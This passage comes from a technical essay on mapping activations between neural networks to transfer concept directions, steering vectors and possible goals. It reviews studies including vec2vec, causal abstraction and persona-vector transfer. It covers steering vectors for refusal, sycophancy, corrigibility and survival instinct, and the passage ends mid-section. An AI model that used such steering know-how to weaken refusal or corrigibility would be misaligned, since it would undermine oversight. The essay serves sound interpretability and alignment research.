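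*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to text encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Its method, vec2vec, uses nonlinear networks to translate each encoder's vectors into a shared space and from there into the other encoder's space. Besides fooling discriminators, the translations have to preserve inner products and return each vector to its starting point after a round trip. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages per encoder, with no passage in common.

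They then checked how often the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector. Across 20 directed pairs of encoders, this happened 82% to 100% of the time. In six of those pairs, however, the encoders descend from the same base model, and the vectors already matched at least 99% of the time without translation. The evidence for translation therefore comes from the other 14 pairs, where untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

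Training was also unreliable. Within a fixed training budget, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy when the encoders shared a base model, but only 3 of 15 did when the encoders were unrelated. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. On medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training text, accuracy for the unrelated pairs fell to between 1% and 60%.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the adversarial training with a nearly orthogonal linear map. The method groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and records the cosine between every two cluster centers. Rotations leave these cosines unchanged, so the two encoders' tables of cosines can be compared without labels. The method searches for the pairing of centers that makes the tables agree best. After 30 such searches, it describes each passage by its similarity to the matched centers, uses these descriptions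 to guess rough pairs of passages across the encoders, and fits a rotation to those pairs. It then alternates between improving the pairs and refitting the map.

This took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and gave 96% to 100% accuracy on the same 20 encoder pairs. Dar describes failures as rare and mild, with accuracy still around 90%. The matching step would have ten equally good solutions for the five points of a regular pentagon, so the method's success suggests that clusters of real text are much less regular.

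A highly accurate map can still be wrong in particular directions. After the last step, Dar's translated vectors had an average cosine of only 0.49 to 0.71 with the correct ones, measured after subtracting the mean. Between half and three quarters of their squared length therefore lay outside the correct direction. Some of this mismatch may reflect differences between the encoders that no rotation can remove. A map could reverse a weak direction and still find the right passage, but it would also reverse any goal read from that direction.

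### Images and captions

Aligning images with captions is harder. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) combined seven vision models with three language models. They used images and captions from the COCO dataset, but never an image together with its own caption. Their method matches cluster centers much as Dar's does, then alternates between assigning captions to images and refitting an orthogonal map.

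Schnaus and colleagues measured the share of candidates that ranked above the true match, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.154, so about 1,540 wrong captions in a set of 10,000 would rank above the right one. CLIP, which trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, scored 0.0006. Schnaus and colleagues call their alignment coarse, meaning that it matches the kind of scene but not the details.

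In the same study, vec2vec had an average error of 0.41 on ten pairs of text encoders, while Dar's method had 0.0003. Schnaus and colleagues averaged over runs instead of taking the best one, because without labels nobody can tell which run is best. I find this the fairer test, since someone translating a goal without labels would have the same problem.

They also found that unpaired alignment works best when the two clouds have similar geometry. Across seven scientific fields, a standard similarity score explained 69% of the variance in their results. But computing that score requires paired examples, so someone who has none cannot use it to tell whether alignment is likely to fail.

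*From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels available within each modality, since all the vision encoders can process the same images and all the text encoders the same texts. It combines the vision encoders into one space and the text encoders into another, then fits a single unpaired map between the two spaces. Ordinary Procrustes fits connect each encoder to its combined space. Over five runs of 21 encoder pairs, the combined approach had no failures, defined as an error above 0.05. Fitting each pair separately with the method of Schnaus and colleagues failed in 68 of the 105 cases, and the adversarial method of Conneau and co-authors failed in all 105.

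The same approach did not work everywhere, as their average ranking errors show:

| Data | Separate unpaired fits | Combined unpaired fit | Fit with true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO images and captions | 0.146 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| English and Chinese sentences | 0.277 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| Radiology images and captions | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Molecules and descriptions | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.056 |

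For radiology and molecules, a much better rotation exists, but it scores lower on the unpaired objective than the near-random maps do, so searching harder would not help. On COCO, when the separate fits were near chance, the combined map also usually scored lower than they did on their objective, even though it was far more accurate. It usually scored higher when the separate fits failed less badly, which means the search had missed a better answer in those cases.

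Yin and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no labels, based on whether maps between other encoders match the same images with the same texts. On COCO, this distinguished good maps from bad ones better than the objective did. But a threshold chosen on COCO flagged 13 of 20 successful maps on another collection.

### Linear maps that fit anything

More flexible maps create ambiguity even when every input has a label. Suppose A's activations on $n$ inputs are linearly independent, which requires $n\le d$. For any targets $Y$ whatsoever, the linear map

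$$M=Y(H_A^\top H_A)^{-1}H_A^\top$$

satisfies $MH_A=Y$ exactly. The targets could be B's activations, B's activations in shuffled order, or random numbers. With 300 inputs at width 4,096, the fit is perfect in each case, and $3{,}796\times4{,}096=15{,}548{,}416$ dimensions of freedom are left over. The same formula produces a readout that matches any 300 scores, so one could "find" a goal that someone had made up by rolling dice.

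Kornblith and co-authors (2019) proved a related result about measures of similarity between networks that stay the same when any invertible linear map is applied to one network's activations. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, such a measure cannot distinguish any two sets of linearly independent activations, because some invertible linear map turns one set into the other.

They recommended centered kernel alignment (CKA), the score behind the 69% figure above. For activations with the mean subtracted, its linear version compares the tables of inner products $K_A=H_A^\top H_A$ and $K_B=H_B^\top H_B$:

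$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(K_A)_{ij}(K_B)_{ij}}{\|K_A\|\,\|K_B\|}$$

Rotation and overall scaling leave CKA unchanged, but stretching one axis can change it. This makes CKA well suited to the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm.

When inputs are few, restricting the maps to rotations does little to prevent a close fit between unrelated sets of vectors. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot fit arbitrary targets exactly. But random vectors in many dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so a rotation can bring one such set close to another. For two unrelated sets of 300 normally distributed vectors at width 4,096, I calculate a CKA of about $d/(d+n)=0.93$, where $d$ is the width and $n$ is the number of vectors in each set. The best rotation brings matched vectors to an average cosine of about 0.98, but the expected cosine for a new pair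 of vectors is zero. Murphy and Brostow use a corrected version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated data.

The following table compares classes of maps under ideal conditions, with no noise and an exact map to find.

| Class of map | Shared inputs that can fix the map | Can it fit $d$ inputs to any independent targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Reorderings | 1, if all units have different values | No |
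| Rotations and reflections | $d$ | No |
| Invertible linear maps | $d$ | Yes |
| Unrestricted nonlinear maps | Every possible input | Yes, and any larger number too |

### Nonlinear maps and the algorithms they find

With nonlinear maps, even unlimited data may not be enough. Suppose A's layer gives every input a different activation. Then one can define a map that takes an activation of A, works out which input produced it, and returns B's activation for that input. It aligns A with any network B on every input. All this shows is that A's layer has not discarded any information. (Some layers do discard information, as in one of the two small networks that Ainsworth and colleagues constructed.)

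*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) makes a more general argument about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher picks a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, changes a variable through the map, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, for any algorithm and any network there is a nonlinear map that aligns them perfectly, even though the test requires the map to support interventions as well as predictions.

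In the addition task, this can happen if a layer only stores the two inputs $a$ and $b$ and has not yet added them. An unrestricted map can compute $a+b$ itself, and the result is then taken to be the network's sum. To change the sum to 3, the map can replace the activation with one from a pair of inputs that add up to 3. If the later layers add correctly, the output becomes 3 and the test succeeds, even though the map, not the layer, computed the sum. Sutter and colleagues got nearly perfect results on two tasks even with randomly initialized, untrained networks.

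If the map is flexible enough, an untrained network could appear to have the goal of reaching the cheese, and under a different map the same network would appear to be avoiding it.

### Held-out inputs and simpler maps

Testing a map on new inputs can expose one that has merely memorized its examples. This works for the shuffled pairs and random targets above, but is less effective against flexible nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues compare their theorem to a form of overfitting, but report that the maps they trained also worked on unseen test data. This need not be surprising, since a map that has learned to add will also add new numbers correctly.

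The other reply is to restrict the maps. A linear map cannot compute much by itself, so if it finds a variable on new inputs, the network has probably done most of the work. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to think that the network represents the variable linearly, and otherwise a trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes objections from both sides: arbitrary linear maps may be too permissive or too restrictive. Small recurrent networks have learned clearly nonlinear representations, although the paper knew of no pretrained language model in which a nonlinear representation had been shown to play a causal role. (Arghal and colleagues' nonlinear map of a grid world does not settle this, since reading information out of a network does not show that the network uses it.)

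Control experiments can help separate what the map contributes from what the network contributes. Murphy and Brostow test their rotations on words left out of the fit, and also fit a rotation to wrongly paired words for comparison. For a goal, one could repeat the whole procedure with an untrained copy of B. If the translated goal passes the same tests in the untrained copy, it came from the map.

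## Experiments that move concept directions between models

Researchers can test an alignment map by using it to transfer a direction with a known meaning to another network and checking whether the direction still works there. They have done this with directions for single words, sentiment, truthfulness and traits such as sycophancy. For each of these, they can also compute a direction within the receiving model and use it as the standard for judging the transferred one.

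### Between sizes of one model family

Models of different sizes from one family are an easy case because they share a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and probably much of their training data. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map from one model to another using only the unembedding vectors for 100,000 tokens. They then applied this map to a steering vector from a hidden layer of the first model and added the result to a hidden layer of the second.

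A map fitted at the output also works in the middle of the network. They attribute this to skip connections, which carry anything added to the residual stream forward to the last layer, where the unembedding matrix acts on it. This agrees with the earlier argument that all layers of a transformer must share one rotation.

Lee and colleagues moved vectors for seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, between Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In most cases, the transferred vector changed the receiving model's answers to two-choice questions in much the same way as that model's own vector did. A toxicity vector moved between GPT-2 models also usually worked about as well as the receiving model's own. However, models in the same family do not always have similar geometry. Token embeddings in the Gemma 2 models were arranged much less alike than in the other families,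 and Lee and colleagues could not explain why.

Chen and colleagues also worked within model families. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Chen's team trained a forward and a reverse map together so that each undoes the other. The team moved sparse autoencoders as well as probes and steering vectors. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, carried steering vectors from small models to larger ones. In one example, a vector from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model made the 9-billion-parameter version write about dogs. To explain such transfers, they suppose that all models trained on similar data draw on one universal space of features. If $z(x)$ describes an input in that space, the source and target models hold

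$$h_S(x)=P_S^\top z(x)+b_S,\qquad h_T(x)=P_T^\top z(x)+b_T$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ select what each model keeps. They conclude that an affine map (a linear map plus an offset) with matrix $P_T^\top(P_S^\top)^+$ carries one model's activations to the other's, where $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse.

This conclusion also requires the source to have kept everything that the target uses, because otherwise the map is not exact. In their framework, the universal space has more dimensions than either model, so $P_S^\top$ discards information that a pseudoinverse cannot recover. A small model that represents dogs can still supply a direction for dogs, but no map can translate a goal that depends on a feature the receiver does not represent.

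### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker moved concept directions between three models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For every ordered pair of models, they fitted an affine map on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia using ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large entries in the map's matrix. They fitted the reverse map separately. Following the two rules derived earlier, they used the forward map to transfer steering directions and the transpose of the reverse map to transfer readouts.

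They tested the readouts on true and false answers to questions and on positive and negative reviews. Their measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so chance is 0.5. If the carried readout reaches $R$ and the receiver's own readout reaches $R_B$, the share it keeps is

$$\rho_{\text{read}}=\frac{R-\tfrac12}{R_B-\tfrac12}$$

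For steering, they used the difference of means. They set its strength so that it disturbed predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount, and measured how far it moved the model towards the true answer or towards positive words. The share $\rho_{\text{steer}}$ is this effect divided by the effect of the receiver's own difference of means.

The table gives both shares in percent, along with controls that use the wrong rule or a rotation.

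| Concept and direction of transfer | Readout | Readout, wrong rule | Readout, rotation | Steering | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama to Qwen | 81 | 62 | 80 | 64 | 61 |
| Truthfulness, Llama to Gemma | 89 | 10 | 89 | 44 | 30 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen to Llama | 83 | 74 | 83 | 54 | 39 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 10 | 90 | 53 | 21 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma to Llama | 91 | 83 | 93 | 62 | −13 |
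| Truthfulness, Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 87 | 90 | 69 | −3 |
| Sentiment, Llama to Qwen | 89 | 84 | 95 | 93 | 85 |
| Sentiment, Llama to Gemma | 86 | −10 | 57 | 72 | 32 |
| Sentiment, Qwen to Llama | 91 | 86 | 95 | 65 | 45 |
| Sentiment, Qwen to Gemma | 91 | 17 | 76 | 70 | 28 |
| Sentiment, Gemma to Llama | 91 | 86 | 93 | 70 | 5 |
| Sentiment, Gemma to Qwen | 91 | 85 | 93 | 81 | 7 |

Under the correct rules, readouts kept 81% to 91% of the receiver's above-chance performance, and steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the receiver's effect. Steering kept a smaller share than the readout in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count at least 80% as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. Steering usually fell between these thresholds, so nine cases were inconclusive. Of the other three, two were strong for both readout and steering, and one was strong for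 the readout and weak for steering. The 12 cases are not independent, since each model takes part in four of the six ordered pairs.

Part of the readouts' advantage over steering arises because AUROC changes little near its maximum, even when the two classes become much less separated. The receivers' own readouts score 0.96 to 0.98. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC can be converted to $d'$, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.66. A readout that loses a third of that distance still has an AUROC of 0.895, or 84% of the above-chance performance. Carried readouts kept 65% to 79% of $d'$. By this measure, steering kept a smaller share than the readouts in nine of the 12 cases, compared with 11 by AUROC. The nine still included all six truthfulness cases.

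Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map can still preserve one direction well when it fits poorly overall. For example, the truthfulness readout from Qwen to Gemma kept 88% of its performance, although the map explained only 13% of the variance on those texts.

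A third concept gives clearer evidence that readouts transfer better than steering directions. Sadeghi and Becker looked for a direction for "unknown", which mostly separated questions that a model declines to answer from those it answers correctly. The receivers' own readouts scored 0.92 to 0.94, further from the ceiling than for the earlier concepts. Carried readouts kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance, or 82% to 92% of $d'$. Carried steering directions produced only 30% to 79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that the receiver's own direction produced, measured on questions that the receiver otherwise answered incorrectly and with low consistency.

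### Using the wrong rule

The controls show how much the choice of rule matters. Sending a readout through the forward map, as if it were a steering direction, transferred almost nothing when the receiver was Gemma. Treating a steering direction as a readout made the transfer worse in all 12 cases, and directions taken from Gemma lost nearly all their effect or steered slightly the wrong way.

Gemma is so sensitive because its readout and steering directions differ greatly. Used as a readout, its difference of means barely detects either concept, with AUROCs of about 0.60 and 0.63, yet adding the same vector to activations steers the model. When the two kinds of direction are more alike, the wrong rule can go unnoticed. From Llama to Qwen, it reduced steering on truthfulness by only a few percentage points.

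The Gemma results also show that the angle between a carried direction and the receiver's own is an unreliable test of whether the translation worked. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference of means, no better than those of directions computed with shuffled labels. Yet they achieved 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own direction, probably because most of Gemma's own vector consists of components unrelated to sentiment, which the carried vectors lack.

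The rotation control helps show whether the maps need to stretch the activations. A rotation fitted on the same neutral texts carried readouts about as well as the affine maps in 10 of the 12 cases. It did clearly worse in the two cases that carried sentiment into Gemma, at 57% and 76% compared with 86% and 91% for the affine maps. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotation, so this experiment doesn't show whether it would also carry steering directions.

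### A vector for every word

Murphy and Brostow did steer with rotations. Their directions come from the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and co-authors introduced in 2026 to find how each layer of a language model influences the words the model produces. The Jacobian here is a matrix of derivatives that gives how much each coordinate of the final residual stream responds to a small change in each coordinate at an earlier layer.

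Let $h_{\ell,p}$ be the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ in the text, and let $h_{L,p'}$ be the stream after the last block at position $p'$. A change at one position can affect that position and later ones, so the method adds up those effects and averages them over contexts $x$ and positions $p$:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{x,p}\Big[\sum_{p'\ge p}\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Big],\qquad v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$$

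Here $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for word $t$, multiplied elementwise by the gains of the final normalization. The result $v_t$ is the word's vector at layer $\ell$. For a small push $\delta$, $v_t\cdot\delta$ estimates how much the push raises the word's score, before the final normalization rescales it.

In a stream with two coordinates, suppose that

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad u_{\text{dog}}=(0,1)$$

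The output score for "dog" depends directly only on the second coordinate. But the later layers add twice the first coordinate to the second, so $v_{\text{dog}}=J^\top u_{\text{dog}}=(2,1)$. Adding $(0.1,0)$ at the earlier layer therefore raises the score by 0.2, even though the score does not depend directly on the first coordinate.

These vectors work well inside the models they come from. In 18 of 19 language models, adding a word's vector at middle depth made that word the top-scoring candidate for at least 92% of the words tested. The added vector was about as long as a typical activation. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions using much shorter vectors, about a tenth of the activation's length for Llama and Qwen and a hundredth for Gemma.

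### One rotation and 300 unseen words

Murphy and Brostow then asked whether a single rotation maps these vectors between language models. They used 17 models from five families, which gave 56 directed pairs across families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on the vectors of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with the fitted words.

Raising the chosen word was easy. In late layers, the rotated vector put the word on top at least as often as the best linear map in 49 of the 56 pairs. At middle depth, it did so 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the linear map and 98.2% for the receiver's own vector.

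Matching the side effects is a harder test. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also favor "puppy" over unrelated words, and a good translation should reproduce the whole pattern. Murphy and Brostow compared the changes caused by the carried vector and by the receiver's own vector for 2,499 other words. They first subtracted each steering vector's average effect and each word's average change so that shared trends could not inflate the match. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

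| Map | Middle depth | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with rescaled axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

A rotation fitted to wrongly paired words scored zero or below, so the result depends on having the right pairs. The plain rotation reached about 92% of the linear map's correlation.

Each of these correlations compares two vectors inside the same receiver, so the same later layers produce both sets of side effects. When two models from different families were each steered with their own vectors for the same words, their side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. A carried vector for "dog" thus mostly produces the receiver's associations with dogs, not those of the model it came from. If the same holds for goals, a translated direction could have the right effect on the target behavior while changing other behavior in ways never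 seen in the source network.

Transfer between language models did not require the Jacobian. A rotation fitted to each word's average activation scored 0.81, and a linear map fitted to the same averages scored 0.89. Raw unembedding vectors scored 0.68, even with an unrestricted linear map. At 20% to 33% of the depth, their score fell to between 0.44 and 0.48, while vectors computed with the Jacobian stayed at 0.85 to 0.86. This suggests a limit to Lee and colleagues' shortcut of fitting the map only at the output, although the two studies measured different things.

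### Does a rotation suffice?

A rotation is enough to transfer a word's main effect between these models, but a more flexible map reproduces its side effects better. If two models' word vectors differed only by a rotation, that rotation would score 1, and no other map could do better. The rotation's lower score is probably not due to unreliable estimates, because vectors computed from two halves of the text agreed almost perfectly.

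The rotation with rescaled axes shows what the linear map adds. Murphy and Brostow used the map

$$W=C_B^{1/2}RC_A^{-1/2}$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are smoothed covariances of the two models' word vectors. It evens out the spread of A's vectors, rotates them, and gives them the spread of B's. Most of the linear map's advantage disappears, so the models seem to differ mainly by a rotation and by how strongly they spread words along different axes.

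Their account of why rotations work starts from inner products. Put the word vectors of A and B, with the mean subtracted, in the rows of matrices $X_A$ and $X_B$. A rotation and one overall scale factor $c$ carry one set onto the other exactly when

$$X_BX_B^\top=c^2X_AX_A^\top$$

These tables of inner products also predict the side effects of small steering pushes, so saying that two models differ by a rotation means that they respond to steering in the same proportions. This doesn't explain why separately trained models should respond alike. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models recover the same relations among concepts because they learn from the same world, but leave testing this to future work.

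As noted earlier, normalization does not explain how well rotations perform relative to linear maps. In small image classifiers trained without normalization layers, their relative performance was at least as good as before. This test is inconclusive too, because the layers that replaced normalization allow only reorderings, sign flips and overall scaling, all of which preserve angles.

### Models that see images

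Murphy and Brostow also carried word vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. They subtracted the vector for one object, added the vector for another, and rotated the result into the part of the network that processes the image. When they applied this change to one half of a picture showing two dogs, the model reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. When they instead replaced that half with a real photo of the object, the figure was 90%. On whole photos, the rotated vectors succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 99% for the model's own vectors. In the image generator SDXL, rotated vectors changed the drawn object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors.

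Word statistics account for part of this success. GloVe vectors are built from counts of which words occur near each other, without any language model. Rotations fitted to GloVe vectors succeeded in 51% of the Qwen3-VL tests and 43% of the SDXL tests. The networks' vectors add something beyond these counts, but much of the shared geometry may reflect which words people use together.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL also learned from paired images and text. To remove that link, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained on ImageNet with category numbers instead of names. They paired each classifier with 23 language models, fitted rotations on at most 588 category names, and tested 120 others. They measured how much steering raised the target category's score relative to the other categories, in nats (units of natural logarithm).

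| Direction of transfer | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to image classifier | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

All 437 pairs showed a positive effect in both directions, and maps fitted to wrongly paired names had almost no effect. But the rotation produced only 23% and 20% of the receiver's own effect. Steering was also imprecise. In the classifiers, about two thirds of the rise went equally to closely related categories, and the intended category ranked above all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

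The rotation reached about 85% of the linear map's effect here, but this comparison is weak evidence about whether a rotation is the right kind of map. Fitting on so few names resulted in a very strong penalty, which pushes the linear map towards the same matched directions that the rotation uses.

Some vision models did not align at all by this method. Murphy and Brostow attached linear classifiers to 14 encoders from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, which learn from images without labels. The resulting Jacobian vectors matched those of language models less closely than vectors from the same encoders with randomized layers did, and the match worsened as the encoders grew. The encoders' activations still resembled those of language models, so two networks can represent categories similarly even when this method finds no shared directions for acting on them.

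### From concepts to long-term objectives

None of these studies moved a verified long-term objective between independently trained networks. The closest results concern character traits. Murphy and Brostow transferred seven persona vectors, each of which steers a chat model towards a trait, between four instruction-tuned models, using rotations fitted only on isolated words, excluding the trait names. The transferred vectors shifted every trait they could test in the intended direction, with on average 57% of the strength of the receiving model's own vectors (95% interval 38% to 78%).

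Some of the behaviors on Lee and colleagues' list sound even more like goals: corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), survival instinct and a preference for immediate reward. They measured these with two-choice questions, one of which asks whether the model would agree to a change in its priorities that makes it more charismatic. A steered model may choose "yes" more often, but this does not establish that it would cooperate if somebody tried to change its priorities.

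The vector for immediate reward also shows how uncertain such labels are. In a middle layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, the tokens closest to it include "straightforward" and "simple". In a later layer, the tokens closest to the reversed vector include "wait" and "delay". The later vector seems to represent impatience, but the earlier one could just as well represent a preference for simple answers. Even a perfect map of the earlier vector into another model would preserve this ambiguity.

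Success in transferring concepts is weaker evidence than success in transferring an objective would be, partly because the receiving model has already learned the concepts. Any model trained on ordinary text distinguishes elephants from dogs and praise from complaints, so the transferred vector only has to activate something the model already represents. An objective that one network acquired from its particular training may have no counterpart in another, but an alignment map would still return a direction for it.

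Steering a network towards a concept also doesn't require it to pursue a goal. In the word experiments, the researchers added the same vector at every position after the first few, so the effect persisted because they kept applying it. An agent with a long-term goal has to choose different actions in different situations because they lead to the same outcome, including when something blocks the usual route. Measuring a higher probability for "elephant" or for one answer to a question doesn't test whether a network can do this.

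Small maze-solving agents would allow a more direct test. One could train two networks from different random initializations, the first to reach cheese and the second to reach another target in mazes that also contain cheese. One would then fit a map between their activations on mazes both have seen, and use it to transfer the supposed goal direction from the first network to the second. The transfer would succeed if the second network then reached the cheese in new mazes, including ones where the agent must first move away from the cheese. A direction that only attracts the agent towards nearby cheese would fail in mazes that require this detour.

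## Networks whose predictions are close but not equal

Two networks trained separately almost never compute exactly the same function, though their predictions may be nearly the same. If their predictions were exactly equal, an invertible linear map would normally relate their last layers and translate readouts between them without error, but this is not guaranteed when the predictions are only nearly equal.

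### What equal predictions imply

An ordinary classifier, like the final layer of a language model described earlier, turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and gives each possible output $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$, where $g(y)$ is the vector for that output. An invertible change of basis for $f(x)$ leaves the predictions unchanged if the output vectors change to match. Adding the same vector to every $g(y)$ also leaves them unchanged. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, if the outputs are diverse enough, an invertible change of basis is the only change to $f$ that can preserve the predictions.

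The proof is short. Suppose networks A and B make equal predictions, and pick a reference output $y_0$. Taking the logarithm of $p(y\mid x)/p(y_0\mid x)$ cancels the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\big(g_A(y)-g_A(y_0)\big)\cdot f_A(x)=\big(g_B(y)-g_B(y_0)\big)\cdot f_B(x)$$

Let $d$ be the width of the last layer. Choose $d$ more outputs and put the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ in the columns of a matrix $L_A$ for A and $L_B$ for B. The equations then combine into $L_A^\top f_A(x)=L_B^\top f_B(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

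$$f_B(x)=M f_A(x),\qquad M=(L_B^\top)^{-1}L_A^\top$$

The matrix $M$ does not depend on $x$, so it translates every last-layer readout exactly, and one can compute it from the output vectors without running either network.

For a last layer of width $d$, the diversity condition requires at least $d+1$ outputs whose differences span the layer. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and a width in the low thousands at most. A classifier with 10 classes and a last layer of width 512 fails it, because its outputs have at most nine independent differences. At least 503 dimensions of the layer therefore have no effect on the predictions and can differ freely between networks. Marconato and co-authors (2025) showed that without the condition, a linear relation still holds on a subspace.

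The theorem grew out of work on nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover hidden causes from mixed signals. Hyvärinen and co-authors (2018) proved that certain contrastive models recover the true causes up to a linear map and an offset if the observations are an invertible function of those causes. Khemakhem and co-authors (2020) proved a similar result for energy-based models. Roeder and colleagues assume nothing about how the data arose, but their theorem relates two networks only to each other, not to anything in the world.

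The theorem also covers only the vector just before the output scores. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the models' last layers were more linearly related to each other than three earlier layers were. The models differ in width and predictions, so the theorem alone does not explain this result.

### Swapping two outputs

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the closeness of two networks' predictions by their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs. They proved that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates the networks' activations.

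A two-dimensional example illustrates their construction. Let network A have four outputs, whose vectors have length $\rho$ and point in the positive and negative directions along the two axes. Each output has one input, whose activation has length 1 and points the same way as the output's vector. Network B is the same except that outputs 3 and 4 swap vectors and their inputs swap activations.

| Input and correct output | Activation in A | Activation in B |
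|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| 2 | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| 3 | $(-1,0)$ | $(0,-1)$ |
| 4 | $(0,-1)$ | $(-1,0)$ |

A linear map that matches the first two rows must be the identity, which gets the last two rows wrong, and adding an offset doesn't fix the mismatch.

For input 1, A's scores for the four outputs are $\rho,0,-\rho,0$ and B's are $\rho,0,0,-\rho$. Both networks choose output 1 and disagree only about two outputs that lose. The other inputs follow the same pattern, and the KL divergence for each is

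$$\frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}}$$

| Length $\rho$ | Probability of the correct output | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 |
| 10 | 99.991% | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 99.99994% | 0.0000046 |

The activations stay the same in every row. As $\rho$ grows, the networks disagree more strongly about the losing outputs, but those outputs become so improbable that the disagreement hardly affects the divergence.

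Suppose a goal in A is met when the correct output is 2 or 3. The readout $(-1,1)$ gives 1 for inputs 2 and 3 and $-1$ for inputs 1 and 4. In B, inputs 2 and 3 lie at opposite points, as do inputs 1 and 4, so every linear readout has the same average over both pairs and none can recover this goal. The readout $(1,1)$, which separates outputs 1 and 2 from outputs 3 and 4, gives exactly the same scores in both networks.

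Canonical correlation analysis measures how much two networks share in this sense by finding pairs of linear readouts, one from each network, that correlate as strongly as possible. The mean correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the activations. In the example it is 0.5, because one pair has correlation 1 and the other has correlation 0. Nielsen and colleagues built larger examples in which the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001 as $\rho$ rose from 3 to 18, while the mean correlation never exceeded 0.001. They also proved that if every input has a single correct output, two such networks can both have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so a near-perfect loss does not determine how the activations are arranged.

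The construction depends on the inputs staying away from the boundaries between outputs. The proof takes the limit separately for each input, which is enough for a finite dataset. But if the activations in the example were spread evenly around the circle, some would always lie near a boundary, where A can give its second most likely output almost half the probability while B gives that output almost none. The average divergence would then tend to $3\ln 2/\pi\approx0.66$ instead of zero. Testing inputs near a boundary is therefore a good way to detect a swap that is hard to see on other inputs.

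### Image classifiers with rearranged classes

To see whether training produces such arrangements, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 image classifiers from different random starts. Each had a two-dimensional last layer, in which the images of each class formed a cluster. Some clusters were neighbors in every network, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, but other neighbors varied. In one network the truck cluster lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. These two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

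This shows that equally good networks can have quite different last layers. But the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, which is large, so it doesn't show the same for networks with nearly equal predictions. Using only two dimensions also makes the problem worse, since each cluster on a circle has only two neighbors. In nine dimensions, ten classes could sit at the corners of a regular simplex, where every pair of corners is equally far apart. Any rearrangement of the corners is a rotation or reflection, so a linear map can undo it.

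### Distances that count improbable outputs

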